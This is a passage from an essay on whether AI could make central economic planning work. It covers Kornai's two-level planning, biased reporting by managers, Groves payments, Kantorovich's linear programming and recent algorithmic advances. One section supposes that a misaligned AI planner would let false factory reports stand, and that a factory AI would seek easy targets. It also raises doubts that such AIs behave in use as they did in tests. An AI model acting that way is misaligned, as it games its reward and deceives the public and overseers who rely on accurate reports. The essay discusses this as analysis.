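Other steps in the argument depend on the limits of human planners. Mises wrote that one man's mind is too weak to grasp the importance of even one of the countless intermediate goods. Hayek ruled out reporting everything to a central board partly because the reports would consist of averages and the board would be too slow to act on them. A machine can keep a separate record for every ship and detect at once that one is sailing half-empty. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, therefore reject the Austrian claim that better computers make no difference to the prospects of planning. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect cameras and sensors to capture what a welder cannot describe. If they are right, the difficulty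 of sharing tacit knowledge may be a human limit too.

Much of the case also assumes that no market operates beside the plan. Mises wrote that state and city enterprises in his day could calculate because the society around them still traded for money. An AI planner that only set taxes, or ran one industry, could calculate for the same reason. Pirrong's warning that the AI would lose the transactions it learns from applies in full only to an AI that allocates everything, and even that AI would not lose its ability to calculate immediately. Mises expected a new socialist state to get by for a while on its memory of market practice, until conditions changed. An AI trained on market data would start in the same position, but with a much fuller record of that practice.

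### Old products and new ones

If the Austrians are right, more computation should make firms better at planning without making national planning work. Boettke and Giguère expect companies to use AI for logistics and inventories, where it can optimize around prices set outside the company. A company that absorbed all its suppliers and rivals would have no outside prices left, and its decisions should then get worse however good its computers were.

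The difference should be greatest with new products. An AI planner with a record of every sale might keep bread and standard grades of steel in supply as reliably as a market does, because this year's demand for them looks much like last year's. It should do worse with goods nobody has bought before, and its shops should fall further behind those of market economies over time. People who blame the failures of planning only on a shortage of data and computing power would expect the gap to narrow. An AI planner that kept introducing new goods as fast as market economies did, and found that people wanted them, would be strong evidence against Hayek. Soviet history cannot settle the matter, because a Soviet manager who thought of a better shoe usually had little to gain from making it.

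## The view that planning failed on incentives and goals

The third view is that planning would have failed even with unlimited computing power and a data line to every factory. People at the factories would still have had reasons to distort their figures. A meter can show that a mill rolled 900 tonnes of steel last week, but not that it could have rolled 1,100. Planners in Moscow also could not have told the computer exactly what to maximize.

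János Kornai, the Hungarian economist who did most to develop this view, came to it after years of trying to make planning work. At 21 he was a communist journalist running the economics section of the party's daily paper. He lost faith in the regime in the mid-1950s but still hoped that mathematics might improve its plans. *Winning a Gamble with Communism* (Skidelsky 2007), a review of Kornai's memoirs, contrasts Hayek's argument about knowledge with Kornai's argument that planners could not give people the right incentives.

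### Two-level planning

A plan for a whole country can take the form of one very large linear program, which is the problem of maximizing a weighted sum of quantities under limits that are also weighted sums. In the mid-1960s Hungary had no computer that could solve such a program directly. Kornai and Liptak (1965), in *Two-Level Planning*, showed how to divide the work between a planning centre and the sectors of the economy:

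1. The centre tells each sector how much to deliver and gives it quotas of materials and labour.
2. Each sector reports back the shadow price of every quota, measured in the sector's own earnings.
3. The centre moves resources from sectors that report low shadow prices to sectors that report high ones.
4. The two sides repeat this until the most that further rounds could gain is too small to matter.

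In Kornai (1975), in *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions*, the sectors' earnings are in foreign currency. If one sector reports a shadow price of 100 for labour and another reports 50, moving a unit of labour from the second to the first raises the country's earnings by about 50. In symbols, let *f*ᵢ(*u*ᵢ) be the most that sector *i* can earn with quotas *u*ᵢ, and let *U* be the country's total resources. The centre wants to

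maximize *f*₁(*u*₁) + *f*₂(*u*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*u*ₙ), subject to *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ ≤ *U*

The centre learns only the slopes of the functions *f*ᵢ, which are the shadow prices. Kornai and Liptak treated the exchange as a game in which the centre chooses quotas and the sectors choose shadow prices, and proved that the value of this game equals the best score in the original program. Each side responds to the average of the other's earlier moves, and with enough rounds the plan comes as close to the best one as the planners want.

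This centre sends out quantities and receives prices, the reverse of Lange's board, which sent out prices and watched quantities. The method also meets part of Hayek's objection, since knowledge of each sector's techniques stays with that sector. But the centre has to trust the sectors' reports. Kornai described its attitude as "Let us believe the sectors". He saw that this trust could be justified if the centre charged each sector for its quotas at the shadow prices the sector had reported, and tolerated no losses. A sector that exaggerated would then run at a loss, but the algorithm includes no such charge.

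Kornai directed a five-year project to apply such methods to the Hungarian economy, with a staff of 150 to 200 at its height. The two-level algorithm was too slow for the trial plan of about 2,000 equations, so the team settled for an approximation. A few years later Hungarian planners solved a new large model directly, so computing was no longer an obstacle for models of this size.

### What the sectors reported

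The data were a harder problem. Kornai used surveys in which the Hungarian Investments Bank compared the estimates in investment applications with what the projects later cost. In 90 projects, the actual cost averaged 22.2 percent more than the estimate. With honest mistakes, the estimates would have been too high about as often as too low, but these tended to be too low. Kornai thought this was because firms and ministries wanted their projects approved, the state was unlikely to stop a project once work had begun, and nobody was penalized for overspending.

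The harder an estimate was for an outsider to check, the larger the error. Machinery had known prices, and it cost only 5.3 percent more than estimated on average. Construction cost 26.7 percent more than estimated, and "other" costs were 63.5 percent over. Some of this difference may reflect how hard building costs are to predict, but that alone would not explain why the errors favoured the applicants.

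A planner could add 22 percent to every estimate. Kornai suggested a similar correction but warned that it would be valid only while the conditions that produced the bias stayed the same. Applicants who learned of it could cut their estimates further. An AI planner could keep revising its correction, but applicants would also be revising their estimates.

Kornai's team had more success in the cotton industry, where it computed which machines the mills needed to meet a fixed production plan. Ordinarily a manager could praise new machines when asking for investment and then claim low capacity when production targets were set. Kornai's model used the same figure for both purposes. Managers who understated the efficiency of modern looms would not get them, because the looms would look like a poor investment, while managers who overstated it would get too few to meet the plan. An accurate figure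 was therefore the safest one to give. Here better computation did reduce misreporting, by combining two decisions that officials had made separately.

In a postscript written in 1972, Kornai argued against two schemes for running an economy by computer, both of which he called "Computopia", a term borrowed from the economist Egon Neuberger. He objected that they assumed people with conflicting interests would pass on information sincerely. In the first scheme, a computer would calculate production orders, and managers would pad their bids as they did under Gosplan. In the second, it would calculate prices for firms told to maximize profit, and managers would overstate their costs to get higher prices. Kornai still wanted mathematical models for long-term investment planning, alongside a market that handled daily production.

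Kornai's experience supports another explanation of planning's failure as well. According to Skidelsky, the project also convinced him that mathematics could not solve Hayek's problem of tracing supply and demand for a million products at once.

### Leaders who never stated a goal

The two-level method needs a score to maximize, and Hungary's leaders never supplied one. Economists often infer a shopper's tastes from repeated purchases, such as weekly choices between beef and pork, but Kornai concluded that planners could not infer the government's goals this way. The leadership approved a long-term plan only every three to five years, with different people in charge and a different international situation. It never had several complete plans to compare. In 1950 it replaced a plan it had already accepted, but that choice would never come up again and so revealed no lasting preference.

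Planners therefore had to guess what their superiors would accept, using party decisions, debates and comments on earlier drafts. Kornai thought the leaders discovered what they wanted during planning, as they learned what was possible, and he did not accuse them of hiding their goals.

As a practical solution, he proposed entering the leaders' known targets as fixed requirements and maximizing something with many uses, such as foreign currency. The country could use any surplus to repay debts or import consumer goods. This works well when the targets already settle most of the plan, but it doesn't help a planner that has to set the targets. Shalizi (2021), in *Planned Economies*, notes that firms don't have this difficulty because their objective in a monetary economy is profit. The planner of a whole economy has to choose an objective, which he calls "a hard, hard political problem".

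### The soft budget constraint

Kornai's best-known idea, the soft budget constraint, explains why even correct prices might not have restrained a Soviet-type firm. A firm has a soft budget constraint if it expects somebody to rescue it when it loses money. It then has little reason to economize on steel, whatever steel costs, so it orders as much as it can get. When most firms behave this way, inputs run short throughout the economy. Maskin (2022), an economist who worked with Kornai, adds in the memorial essay *János Kornai* that officials may keep goods scarce on purpose, since scarcity gives them the power to ration.

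Economists disagree about how general the shortages were. The British economist Richard Portes found shortages of particular consumer goods but no evidence of economy-wide excess demand for them, and Skidelsky reports that Portes and Kornai never resolved their disagreement. Capitalist governments also rescue failing firms, such as banks considered too big to fail, but Kornai claimed that rescues were far more common under socialism.

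Maskin gives two of Kornai's reasons why states bail out failing enterprises. Governments that own factories fear being blamed for the job losses when one closes, and a bank that is the only lender finds it hard to refuse a second loan. To illustrate the second reason with invented figures, suppose a state bank lends 100 million rubles for a plant that turns out badly. The half-built plant is worth nothing, but another 60 million would finish it and bring in 90 million. The first loan is lost either way, so the bank does best to lend the 60 million. The country has then spent 160 million to get 90 million, and managers have learned that they can safely propose bad projects.

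Greater intelligence does not solve this problem, because lending the 60 million is the right decision once the 100 million is gone. An AI planner that always chose the best course from today on would rescue the plant every time. To discourage bad projects, it would have to commit in advance to refusing, and then refuse even when that looked wasteful. Maskin and Mathias Dewatripont explored how splitting credit among many lenders can make refusal more credible. A bank too small to make the second loan has to bring in another lender and share the returns, so it gains less from keeping the plant open.

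### Making honesty pay

Kornai's cotton managers had reason to be accurate because an error in either direction would have hurt them. In 1972, the economist Leonid Hurwicz gave the name "incentive-compatible" to rules under which each participant does best by reporting truthfully. He later shared a Nobel Prize with Maskin and Roger Myerson for the theory of such rules.

One result in that theory, the revelation principle, limits what any planning procedure can achieve. Suppose managers bluff and pad their bids under some procedure. Now suppose each manager instead enters the true figures into a program, which submits the same bid the manager would have made. The outcome is the same, and no manager gains by lying to the program, because it already bids in the manager's interest. So any result that a procedure can reach with self-interested managers can also be reached by one in which telling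 the truth is each manager's best choice. If no truthful procedure can reach a result, no amount of computing power will make it reachable. The planner can get around this limit only by checking more of the facts for itself.

The American economist Theodore Groves devised a way of paying people so that they do best by telling the truth. Suppose central planners have three wagons of steel to divide between two factories. Only the factory managers know how many rubles of output each extra wagon would add.

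| | First wagon | Second wagon | Third wagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory A | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Factory B | 80 | 40 | 10 |

The best plan gives two wagons to A and one to B, for a total of 230. If steel is free and managers' bonuses rise with output, both managers will exaggerate to get more of it. Under a Groves scheme, the centre charges each factory for the output the other loses because of its share, and managers receive a percentage of what is left. Factory B would produce 130 with all three wagons but produces 80 with one, so A pays the difference of 50. By the same reasoning, B pays 30. This leaves A with 100 and B with 50.

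Now suppose B's manager claims that a second wagon is worth 70 there. B gets two wagons and produces 120, but A's output falls to 90, so B's charge rises to 90. That leaves B with 30, which is 20 less than if the manager had told the truth. The charge makes the manager bear the country's whole loss from the lie, which is also 20, because a wagon worth 60 at A has gone to B, where it is worth 40.

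The general formula for the payment to factory *i* is

*t*ᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ *v*ⱼ(*x*) − *h*ᵢ

Here *x* is the allocation, *v*ⱼ(*x*) is the value that factory *j* reports for it, and *h*ᵢ is any amount that does not depend on factory *i*'s own report. A negative payment is a charge. Factory *i*'s output plus its payment equals the total for all the factories minus *h*ᵢ, which it can't influence, so it wants the centre to find the best allocation. In the example, *h*ᵢ is what the other factory could produce with all the steel.

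If the centre sets *h*ᵢ to zero, it has to pay 80 to A and 150 to B, a total equal to the two factories' combined output. Charging the factories avoids that expense, but the centre is then left with 80, and refunding it according to what each factory paid would weaken the incentive. The incentive also depends on the factories bearing the charges themselves. If a ministry covers B's bill of 90, as it would under a soft budget constraint, B's manager loses nothing by exaggerating.

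Managers can also collude. If A reports that a third wagon is worth nothing and B reports the same for its second and third, the steel goes to the same places but both charges fall to zero.

Finally, the centre learns from honest reports what every factory can do, and it may use them to set harder targets the next year. Managers who expect this will hold back now, which economists call the ratchet effect. The centre therefore has to promise not to use the reports against the managers who gave them. It might keep that promise more reliably if a published program set the targets instead of a ministry, as long as nobody could order changes to the program.

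### When the planner is an agent too

Groves payments give factories a reason to be honest with the planner, but they don't make the planner serve the public. Factories act on the planner's behalf and the planner acts on the public's, so economists call both of them agents. Gosplan's officials had interests of their own. An AI planner has the aims its training gave it, which may differ from those its developers intended.

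A flaw in the planner's goal can make problems with factories' incentives worse. Suppose developers trained an AI planner to raise the share of factories that report meeting their targets. A false report would serve that goal as well as a true one, so the planner would have no incentive to expose false reports, which would benefit the factories at the public's expense.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, Gmeiner and Harper argue that programmers would have to translate political goals into code, and that elected officials would be responsible for the results but depend on the programmers to explain them. They expect managers to feed the system false data to attract resources, much as some motorists put mannequins in the passenger seat to use carpool lanes. They also expect the system to learn what officials "really want" from how the officials change its instructions.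 Gmeiner and Harper count this as an advantage, but a system that learned this well would serve the officials even when voters wanted something else. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, also lists truthful reporting and political power among the problems that AI would not solve.

Defenders of AI planning can reasonably reply that a program, unlike a Soviet official, has no career or family to protect. Its developers can run copies of it through thousands of simulated economies, send it false reports to see whether it catches them, and examine its internal workings, which nobody could do to a minister. AI systems could also replace the factory managers, so fewer reports would come from people with something to hide.

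This would remove some familiar motives for lying, but training can create others. If developers had rewarded a factory's AI for meeting targets, it would have the same reason as a human manager to ask for easy ones. Inspection helps only if the inspectors can interpret what they find and the system behaves in use as it did in tests, and developers cannot yet be sure of either. Still, the developers of an AI planner have some control over its aims and can test it before giving it any power, whereas Gosplan had to take its officials' motives as it found them. The extra level could therefore be better or worse than the human one it replaced.

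### Which errors should remain

If this view is right, faster computers will not make planners' figures accurate unless the rewards that shape what people report also change. The remaining errors should favour whoever supplied the figures and be largest where nobody else can check them, as they were in the Hungarian estimates. Sensors should correct reports of what a factory made sooner than reports of what it could have made. Ending rescues of failing enterprises should improve results even without faster computers.

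The view also implies that two equally capable AI planners with the same data could draw up different plans for the same country because different people had set their goals, and that more computing would not show which plan was better. It would count against the view if managers who could gain by lying and had no reward for honesty still sent an AI planner accurate reports for years. If that planner still failed to invent new products such as the Walkman, the failure would be consistent with what Hayek's followers believe.

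## Can a plan for a whole economy be computed?

The material balances described earlier aim only to match the supply of each good to its planned uses. Finding the best plan is a harder calculation, and people who blame the Soviet failure on a lack of computers have to show that a computer could finish it. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked out how to begin such a calculation in 1939, while helping a plywood trust.

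### The plywood problem

Leonid Kantorovich was a full professor of mathematics at 22. According to Gardner's *L. V. Kantorovich* (1990), by the late 1930s he felt burned out by pure mathematics, and the threat from Nazi Germany made him want to do something practical. He agreed to help the laboratory of the Plywood Trust, which had eight peeling machines and five kinds of wood. Some machines were relatively better at one kind than at another. The trust's engineers wanted to divide the machines' time to produce as much wood as possible in the fixed proportions the trust needed.

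Kantorovich (1960), in *Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, the English translation of his 1939 booklet, estimated that the textbook approach of trying every possibility would mean solving about a billion systems of equations, far too many to work through. He instead gave each kind of wood a number that works like a price, which he called a resolving multiplier.

Gardner illustrates the method with two machines and two kinds of wood, here called birch and pine, which the plant needs in equal amounts. The old machine can peel 10 units of either wood a day, and the new one can peel 20 of birch or 40 of pine.

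1. Guess the multipliers, say 5 for birch and 3 for pine.
2. Give each machine the wood on which it earns more. The old machine earns 50 on birch and 30 on pine, so it peels birch. The new one earns 100 on birch and 120 on pine, so it peels pine. The plant gets 10 units of birch and 40 of pine.
3. Raise the multiplier of the wood that is short until another machine can earn as much on it. With birch at 6, the new machine earns 120 on either wood.
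4. Divide that machine's day so that the totals match. Half a day on each wood gives 10 units of birch and 20 of pine, and the plant now gets 20 of each.

If each machine had simply peeled equal amounts of both woods, the plant would have got about 18 of each.

The Plywood Trust's actual problem took several more rounds, and the answer raised output by 5 percent without any new equipment. There was little to gain because the trust's machines were much alike. Kantorovich estimated that solving such a problem by hand took five or six hours, and that checking an answer took 10 to 15 minutes. The plan was also easy to follow, since it used only twelve of the forty possible pairings of machine and wood, and half the machines peeled one kind of wood all day.

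Another of his examples shows why managers might never notice this kind of waste. Three excavators had to do three kinds of earthmoving, which took 322 hours with a poor assignment and 282 with the best one. Even under the poor assignment, every machine was busy and met its norm, so none of the usual indicators would have revealed the loss.

### From the workshop to Gosplan

Kantorovich soon wanted to plan the whole Soviet economy this way. Gardner explains that the same reasoning applies to a country if its production possibilities are convex, meaning that any mixture of two feasible plans is also feasible. The best national plan then has a multiplier for every good and every scarce resource. Planners had treated land, water and forests as free, but the multipliers showed that they were not. Gardner considers Kantorovich's central insight to be that a plan cannot be the best one unless it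 has corresponding prices.

In the 1939 booklet Kantorovich wrongly dismissed the worry that official procedures would get in the way, writing that if the gains were large enough, "there is no doubt that such changes will be made". After the first winter of the siege of Leningrad, he finished a manuscript on national planning and sent it to Gosplan. A Gosplan meeting condemned it in 1943 (Uchoa and Sadykov, 2024, *Kantorovich and Zalgaller (1951)*).

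One objection was that the calculations would need vast numbers of people, which was reasonable when people did the sums. The main objections were ideological. Marxist doctrine held that the labour in a good determines its value, whereas a multiplier also reflects how scarce the good is. Kantorovich's programs treated labour as one resource among others. A speaker at the meeting said that "the fascist Pareto" had already proposed an optimum, which was a dangerous comparison in wartime Moscow. Officials discussed in private whether to arrest Kantorovich.

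Kantorovich gave up economics and did not teach the method at the university until 1956, three years after Stalin's death. By then he was calling the multipliers "objectively determined valuations" to make them sound less like prices. The manuscript was published in 1959. Before it appeared, the American mathematician George Dantzig had independently developed the same kind of mathematics and devised the simplex method, the first procedure able to solve any linear program. Kantorovich shared the 1975 Nobel Prize in economics with Tjalling Koopmans.

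A plan can also work for one plant and disrupt others. In 1948 and 1949 Kantorovich's colleague Viktor Zalgaller used the method to cut sheet metal with less waste at the Egorov railway-car plant in Leningrad. Gardner, drawing on the economist Aron Katsenelinboigen, writes that scrap fell by half, leaving nearby steel plants short of scrap to melt down. The Communist Party's Leningrad headquarters summoned Kantorovich for allegedly sabotaging the economy, and he escaped trouble because the military needed him for the atomic program. Uchoa and Sadykov confirm the work at the plant but do not mention the summons. If the story is accurate, the cutting plan was right for the plant, but the steelworks' plan still assumed the old quantity of scrap. A calculation that included both would have revealed the conflict. That is a reason to want one program for the whole economy, but including every such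 link also makes the program very large.

### A plan with two products

A linear program small enough to solve on paper shows what the multipliers, now usually called shadow prices, do and do not tell a planner. Suppose that a works makes pumps and boilers. Each product takes a tonne of steel, but a pump takes two weeks of labour and a boiler takes one. The works has 40 tonnes of steel and 60 weeks of labour, and the planners count a pump as worth 3 points and a boiler as worth 2. With *x* pumps and *y* boilers, the problem is to

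maximize 3*x* + 2*y*, subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 40 and 2*x* + *y* ≤ 60

where neither *x* nor *y* can be negative. On a graph, the feasible plans fill a four-sided area, and at least one of its corners is always a best plan.

| Pumps | Boilers | Steel used | Labour used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |

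The best plan is 20 pumps and 20 boilers, which scores 100. With one more tonne of steel, the works could make 19 pumps and 22 boilers and score 101. With one more week of labour instead, it could make 21 pumps and 19 boilers, which also scores 101. The shadow prices of steel and labour are therefore both 1.

The shadow prices also solve a linear program of their own, called the dual. It looks for a price *p* for steel and a price *w* for labour that make the works' resources as cheap as possible, on the condition that no product is worth more than its inputs:

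minimize 40*p* + 60*w*, subject to *p* + 2*w* ≥ 3 and *p* + *w* ≥ 2

The answer is *p* = *w* = 1, which values the resources at 100, the same as the best plan's score. The two totals always match when a best plan exists, which makes an answer easy to check. At these prices, every pump and boiler uses resources worth at least its points, so no plan can score more than the resources' total value of 100, and a plan that scores 100 must be the best.

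Now suppose the works has 60 weeks of labour but reports 50. The computer recommends 10 pumps and 30 boilers, worth 90. Society loses 10 points, one for each hidden week. Both shadow prices are still 1, so nothing in the output looks odd. If the works reports only 35 weeks, the computer recommends 35 boilers and no pumps, worth 70. Some steel is left over, so its shadow price drops to 0 while labour's rises to 2. Planners who trusted those prices would take steel from the works and send it workers it did not need.

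Now suppose the report is honest, but the planners decide that a pump is worth 1 point and a boiler 2. The best plan becomes 40 boilers and no pumps. Twenty weeks of labour go unused, so labour's shadow price falls to 0 and steel's rises to 2, even though the works, its workers and its techniques have not changed. Shadow prices depend on the goal as well as on the reports. A faster computer would reach the same answers sooner.

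Kantorovich expected critics to complain about unreliable data. He replied that if you choose the larger of two eggs, it may turn out to be rotten, but if you choose the 500 largest out of 1,000, you will almost certainly do well. This argument works when errors are as likely to be too high as too low, but not for the errors Kornai found in Hungary, where investment applicants tended to understate their costs. A program that selects the cheapest projects will tend to pick the ones whose sponsors understated most.

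### A thousand years for one plan

How long a national plan would take depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. Shalizi, in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, started from the best guarantee he knew of in 2012. For a linear program with *n* variables and *m* constraints, it put the number of arithmetic steps in proportion to

(*m* + *n*)¹·⁵ *n*² log(1/*ε*)

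where *ε* is the error that the planners will accept. If the constraints increase in step with the variables, the work grows roughly as *n*³·⁵.

Good commercial software of the time could solve a linear program with some 12 million variables in minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. Shalizi cut this to one second for the sake of argument. Twelve million variables would cover the products that Nove counted, but not their locations. A plan has to include locations to arrange transport, since a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow. Even a thousand locations, which Shalizi considered a very low figure, would mean a thousand times as many variables. The work would increase by a factor of 1,000³·⁵, or about 30 billion, and one second would become roughly a thousand years.

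Accepting a rougher plan would not save planners much time, because computing time depends only logarithmically on the permitted error, *ε*. Splitting the economy into independent problems would save a great deal, but nearly every industry draws on the same pool of labour, which prevents a clean split. Planners could still ignore some of the connections between industries and have many computers each plan a part of the economy. Shalizi observes that each computer would then resemble a firm, and the mismatches between their plans would resemble those in a market.

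The calculation is good evidence against solving one enormous linear program with the methods of 2012. It is weaker evidence against planning in general, because the formula gives an upper limit for every linear program, and an economy may be easier than the worst case. Similar forecasts have also become outdated quickly. In 1990 Gardner wrote that computers could not handle a detailed national plan because it would need hundreds of thousands of multipliers, but by 2012 a desktop machine could solve problems with millions of variables.

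### Whether prices are easier to find

In *Red Plenty*, someone calculates that Glushkov's scheme, with fifty million variables and five million constraints, would take the best computer of the time a hundred million years. Glushkov's rivals hope to avoid this by calculating only prices.

This saves so little because the dual program contains the same numbers as the original, with the rows and columns exchanged, so a method that can solve one can solve the other. Shalizi reported that, as far as anyone knew, finding the best prices was as hard as finding the best plan. He did not rule out a shortcut but thought that anyone who relied on one should produce it.

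Prices alone may not be enough, even once the planners have them. At a price of 1 for steel and 1 for labour, a pump is worth 3 points and costs 3 to make, while a boiler is worth 2 and costs 2. Both break even, so a manager who knew only the prices would have no reason to make 20 of each rather than 30 pumps or nothing. The planners would have to send quantities too, or keep adjusting the prices in response to shortages, as Lange's board did.

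Traders in a market can arrive at prices without anyone solving the dual. Shalizi cites work by Robert Axtell in which people trading in pairs come close to a set of equilibrium prices in a number of steps that grows only as *n*². With a thousand times as many goods, that is a million times the work, far less than 30 billion times. But the prices depend on who happened to trade with whom first, and they need not be the ones a planner would choose. Each step is also a real exchange, which takes much longer than a step in a computer.

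### Cockshott's shortcut

Some readers answered Shalizi by pointing to the paper in which Cockshott had called the market a slow computer. It takes advantage of the fact that a table of inputs for a whole economy is sparse, meaning that almost all its entries are zero. A shoe factory uses leather, thread, glue and electricity, but it has no use for most of the other twelve million products. If each product needs *k* inputs on average, a computer can find a consistent plan in a time proportional to

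*k* *n* log(1/*ε*)

The procedure starts with a guess and corrects it in rounds, much as in the earlier steel example. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 12 billion combinations of product and place with 100 inputs each. A round then takes 1.2 trillion multiplications, which a machine that does a trillion a second finishes in just over a second. If each round halves the error, thirty rounds reduce it to a billionth of its original size. If the number of products grows a thousandfold, so does the time, so a calculation that took one second takes 17 minutes instead of a thousand years.

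Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, accepted this arithmetic and noted that mathematicians had known such methods since the early nineteenth century. He objected that the methods solve a different problem, in which planners have already decided how much of every good they want and there is only one way to make each good, using inputs in fixed proportions. Kantorovich's plywood problem existed only because there were several ways to do the job. Planners also cannot pick the most efficient technique in advance. Unless one technique uses less of every input, the most efficient choice depends on the relative value of the inputs, which the calculation is supposed to find.

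Shalizi is right that adding up the inputs for a plan is not the same as choosing the plan. But adding up the inputs was most of what Gosplan was trying to do. Gosplan stopped after one and a half rounds of negotiation, and a modern computer with accurate norms could have finished the job quickly.

Sparse tables can help with the harder problem too. Some newer solvers for linear programs do little more than multiply by the table repeatedly, so each round takes about as much computation as one of Cockshott's. They may need many more rounds, and the number is hard to predict, but the work doesn't have to grow as the 2012 formula suggests.

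### The results of 2026

Theorists have also improved the guarantees that cover every linear program. The best ones now depend largely on how quickly a computer can multiply two square tables of numbers, called matrices. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps for tables with *n* rows and columns. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch, reports that Google DeepMind lowered the exponent to below 2.37117 in August 2026 and that OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, explained the result and gave an explicit procedure. In November OpenAI proved that no procedure built from ordinary arithmetic operations can have a lower exponent.

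If this exponent also applies to linear programs, Shalizi's thousandfold increase in size multiplies the work by 1,000²·²⁵, or about 5.6 million. A one-second computation would then take about 65 days instead of a thousand years. The exponent may not apply, because the guarantee for linear programs includes another term that may now be larger. That term grows no faster than *n*²·⁵, so even in the worst case the computation would take about a year.

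*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that on 24 November OpenAI also settled a famous question about linear programming with a new algorithm. Older methods with good guarantees could need more steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of variables and constraints, regardless of how many digits the numbers have. This matters a great deal to theorists, but it would have made little difference to Gosplan, because its norms were seldom accurate to more than a few digits.

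Such results change practice less than one might expect, partly because they describe what happens as problems grow without limit. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, gives an extreme example from outside planning. OpenAI's new method for satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, falls back on exhaustive search unless the number of variables has at least ten trillion trillion digits. The fastest known methods for multiplying matrices have likewise tended to save time only at sizes that nobody uses.

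Guarantees also have to cover the worst case, which may never come up. The mathematician Sophie Huiberts makes this point about another of OpenAI's November results, which shows that the textbook form of the simplex method must sometimes take an enormous number of steps. According to Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the smallest example has a number of dimensions that is itself ten billion billion digits long. Working programs also depart from the textbook form, for instance by changing a problem's limits very slightly to avoid getting stuck.

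The practical performance of solvers is therefore better evidence. Linear programs with millions of variables were routine in 2012, and power-grid operators now rely on linear programs every day. AI systems have also started to write solution methods. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) gave language models a single prompt that described a type of problem, such as managing an inventory or choosing which products to stock, and asked for an algorithm. The strongest model's algorithms matched or beat the best existing methods on almost all of the test cases, which the model had not seen. An AI planner might likewise design an algorithm for the particular structure of a national plan, which would make guarantees about arbitrary programs even less relevant. But Baek's problems all came with a clear goal and a complete description.

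Limits on computing power alone no longer seem a good reason to think a national linear program is impossible. A consistent plan is easy to compute, and finding the best linear plan for billions of variables now looks like a hard engineering problem rather than a computation that would take a thousand years. But real economies do not fit neatly into linear programs.

### Fixed costs

In a linear program, the ten-thousandth pump takes the same inputs as the first. But in many industries average costs fall as output grows, which economists call increasing returns. For example, an airliner from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel whether it carries five passengers or a hundred.

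Suppose, with invented figures, that a town needs 10 tonnes of castings. Small workshops can make them for 5 rubles a tonne. A foundry costs 30 rubles to open and then 1 ruble a tonne to run. The whole order would cost 50 rubles from the workshops or 40 from the foundry, but splitting it equally would cost 60, because the town would pay to open the foundry and then use it for only half the order. With a budget of 50 rubles, the town could afford to use either producer alone but not to split the order equally between them. This violates the convexity on which Kantorovich's national plan depends.

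Prices also stop working, because no price per tonne would lead the foundry to open and make the right amount. Lange told managers to expand output until one more unit cost as much to make as it sold for. For the foundry, that means a price of 1 ruble per tonne and a loss of 30 rubles. At any higher price, each extra tonne adds to profit, so a manager who took the price as given would want to keep producing past ten tonnes.

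Shalizi points out that no general method can solve large problems of this kind efficiently. He adds that they are difficult for markets too, because markets tend to end up with monopolies or with whichever producer happened to grow first. An AI planner could therefore do better than the market in such an industry even if its plan were far from the best one.

### Choices that cannot be split

A linear program may also recommend building 0.4 of a steel mill. Rounding sometimes fixes this. Kantorovich proposed choosing among two or three designs for each of 100 to 200 buildings so that together they would fit the available cement, brick and metal. If there are ten shared limits, a linear program has a best plan that splits no more than ten buildings between designs, and an engineer can choose the designs for those by hand. Rounding is much riskier for a canal or a nuclear power station, where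 one decision changes a large part of the plan.

Exact answers can then require a search through combinations. Sixty yes-or-no projects can be combined in more than a billion billion ways. Good solvers rule out most combinations without checking them individually, but how well this works varies greatly between problems. ojAlgo's *MIP Benchmark* (2026) began with 148 test problems involving whole-number choices, none with more than 1,000 variables. No solver solved all of them, and each solved some that others could not. Even a small problem with whole-number choices can be harder to solve than an ordinary linear program with millions of variables.

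AI is making progress here as well. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, took 11 to 34 minutes to prove which solutions were optimal for three open problems in the standard test library. One of those solutions dated from 2019 and had taken 11 hours of conventional computing to find. A planner seldom needs proof that a plan is optimal, since a plan within 1 percent of the best would be far better than anything Gosplan produced. But the planner does need a limit on how much better another plan could be, in order to know whether the plan is within 1 percent of the best or 20.

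### Plans for an uncertain future

A plan that is best for the expected conditions can be a poor one when they change. The pump and boiler plan uses all the steel and labour, as the best plans often do. If illness cuts the labour to 50 weeks after the works has made its 20 pumps, only 10 weeks remain for boilers. The works then makes 10 boilers and scores 80 points, although it could have scored 90 if it had known about the lost labour from the start.

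Planners can include uncertainty in the program by listing possible futures and choosing what to do in each. If each of the next ten harvests may be good or bad, there are 1,024 possible histories, and the program becomes about a thousand times larger. By the 2012 formula, ten uncertain harvests would add as much work as a thousand locations. Recalculating the plan whenever news arrives takes much less computation, and a computer can do it far more often than Gosplan could, but planners still have to decide today how much grain to store and which power stations to start building.

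Planners can describe the uncertainty in harvests beforehand, so they can assign a probability to a drought and work out how large a reserve it justifies. They cannot do this for a product nobody has thought of, because it has no row in the table and appears in none of the 1,024 histories.

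## How much did the Soviet Union lose by misallocating resources?

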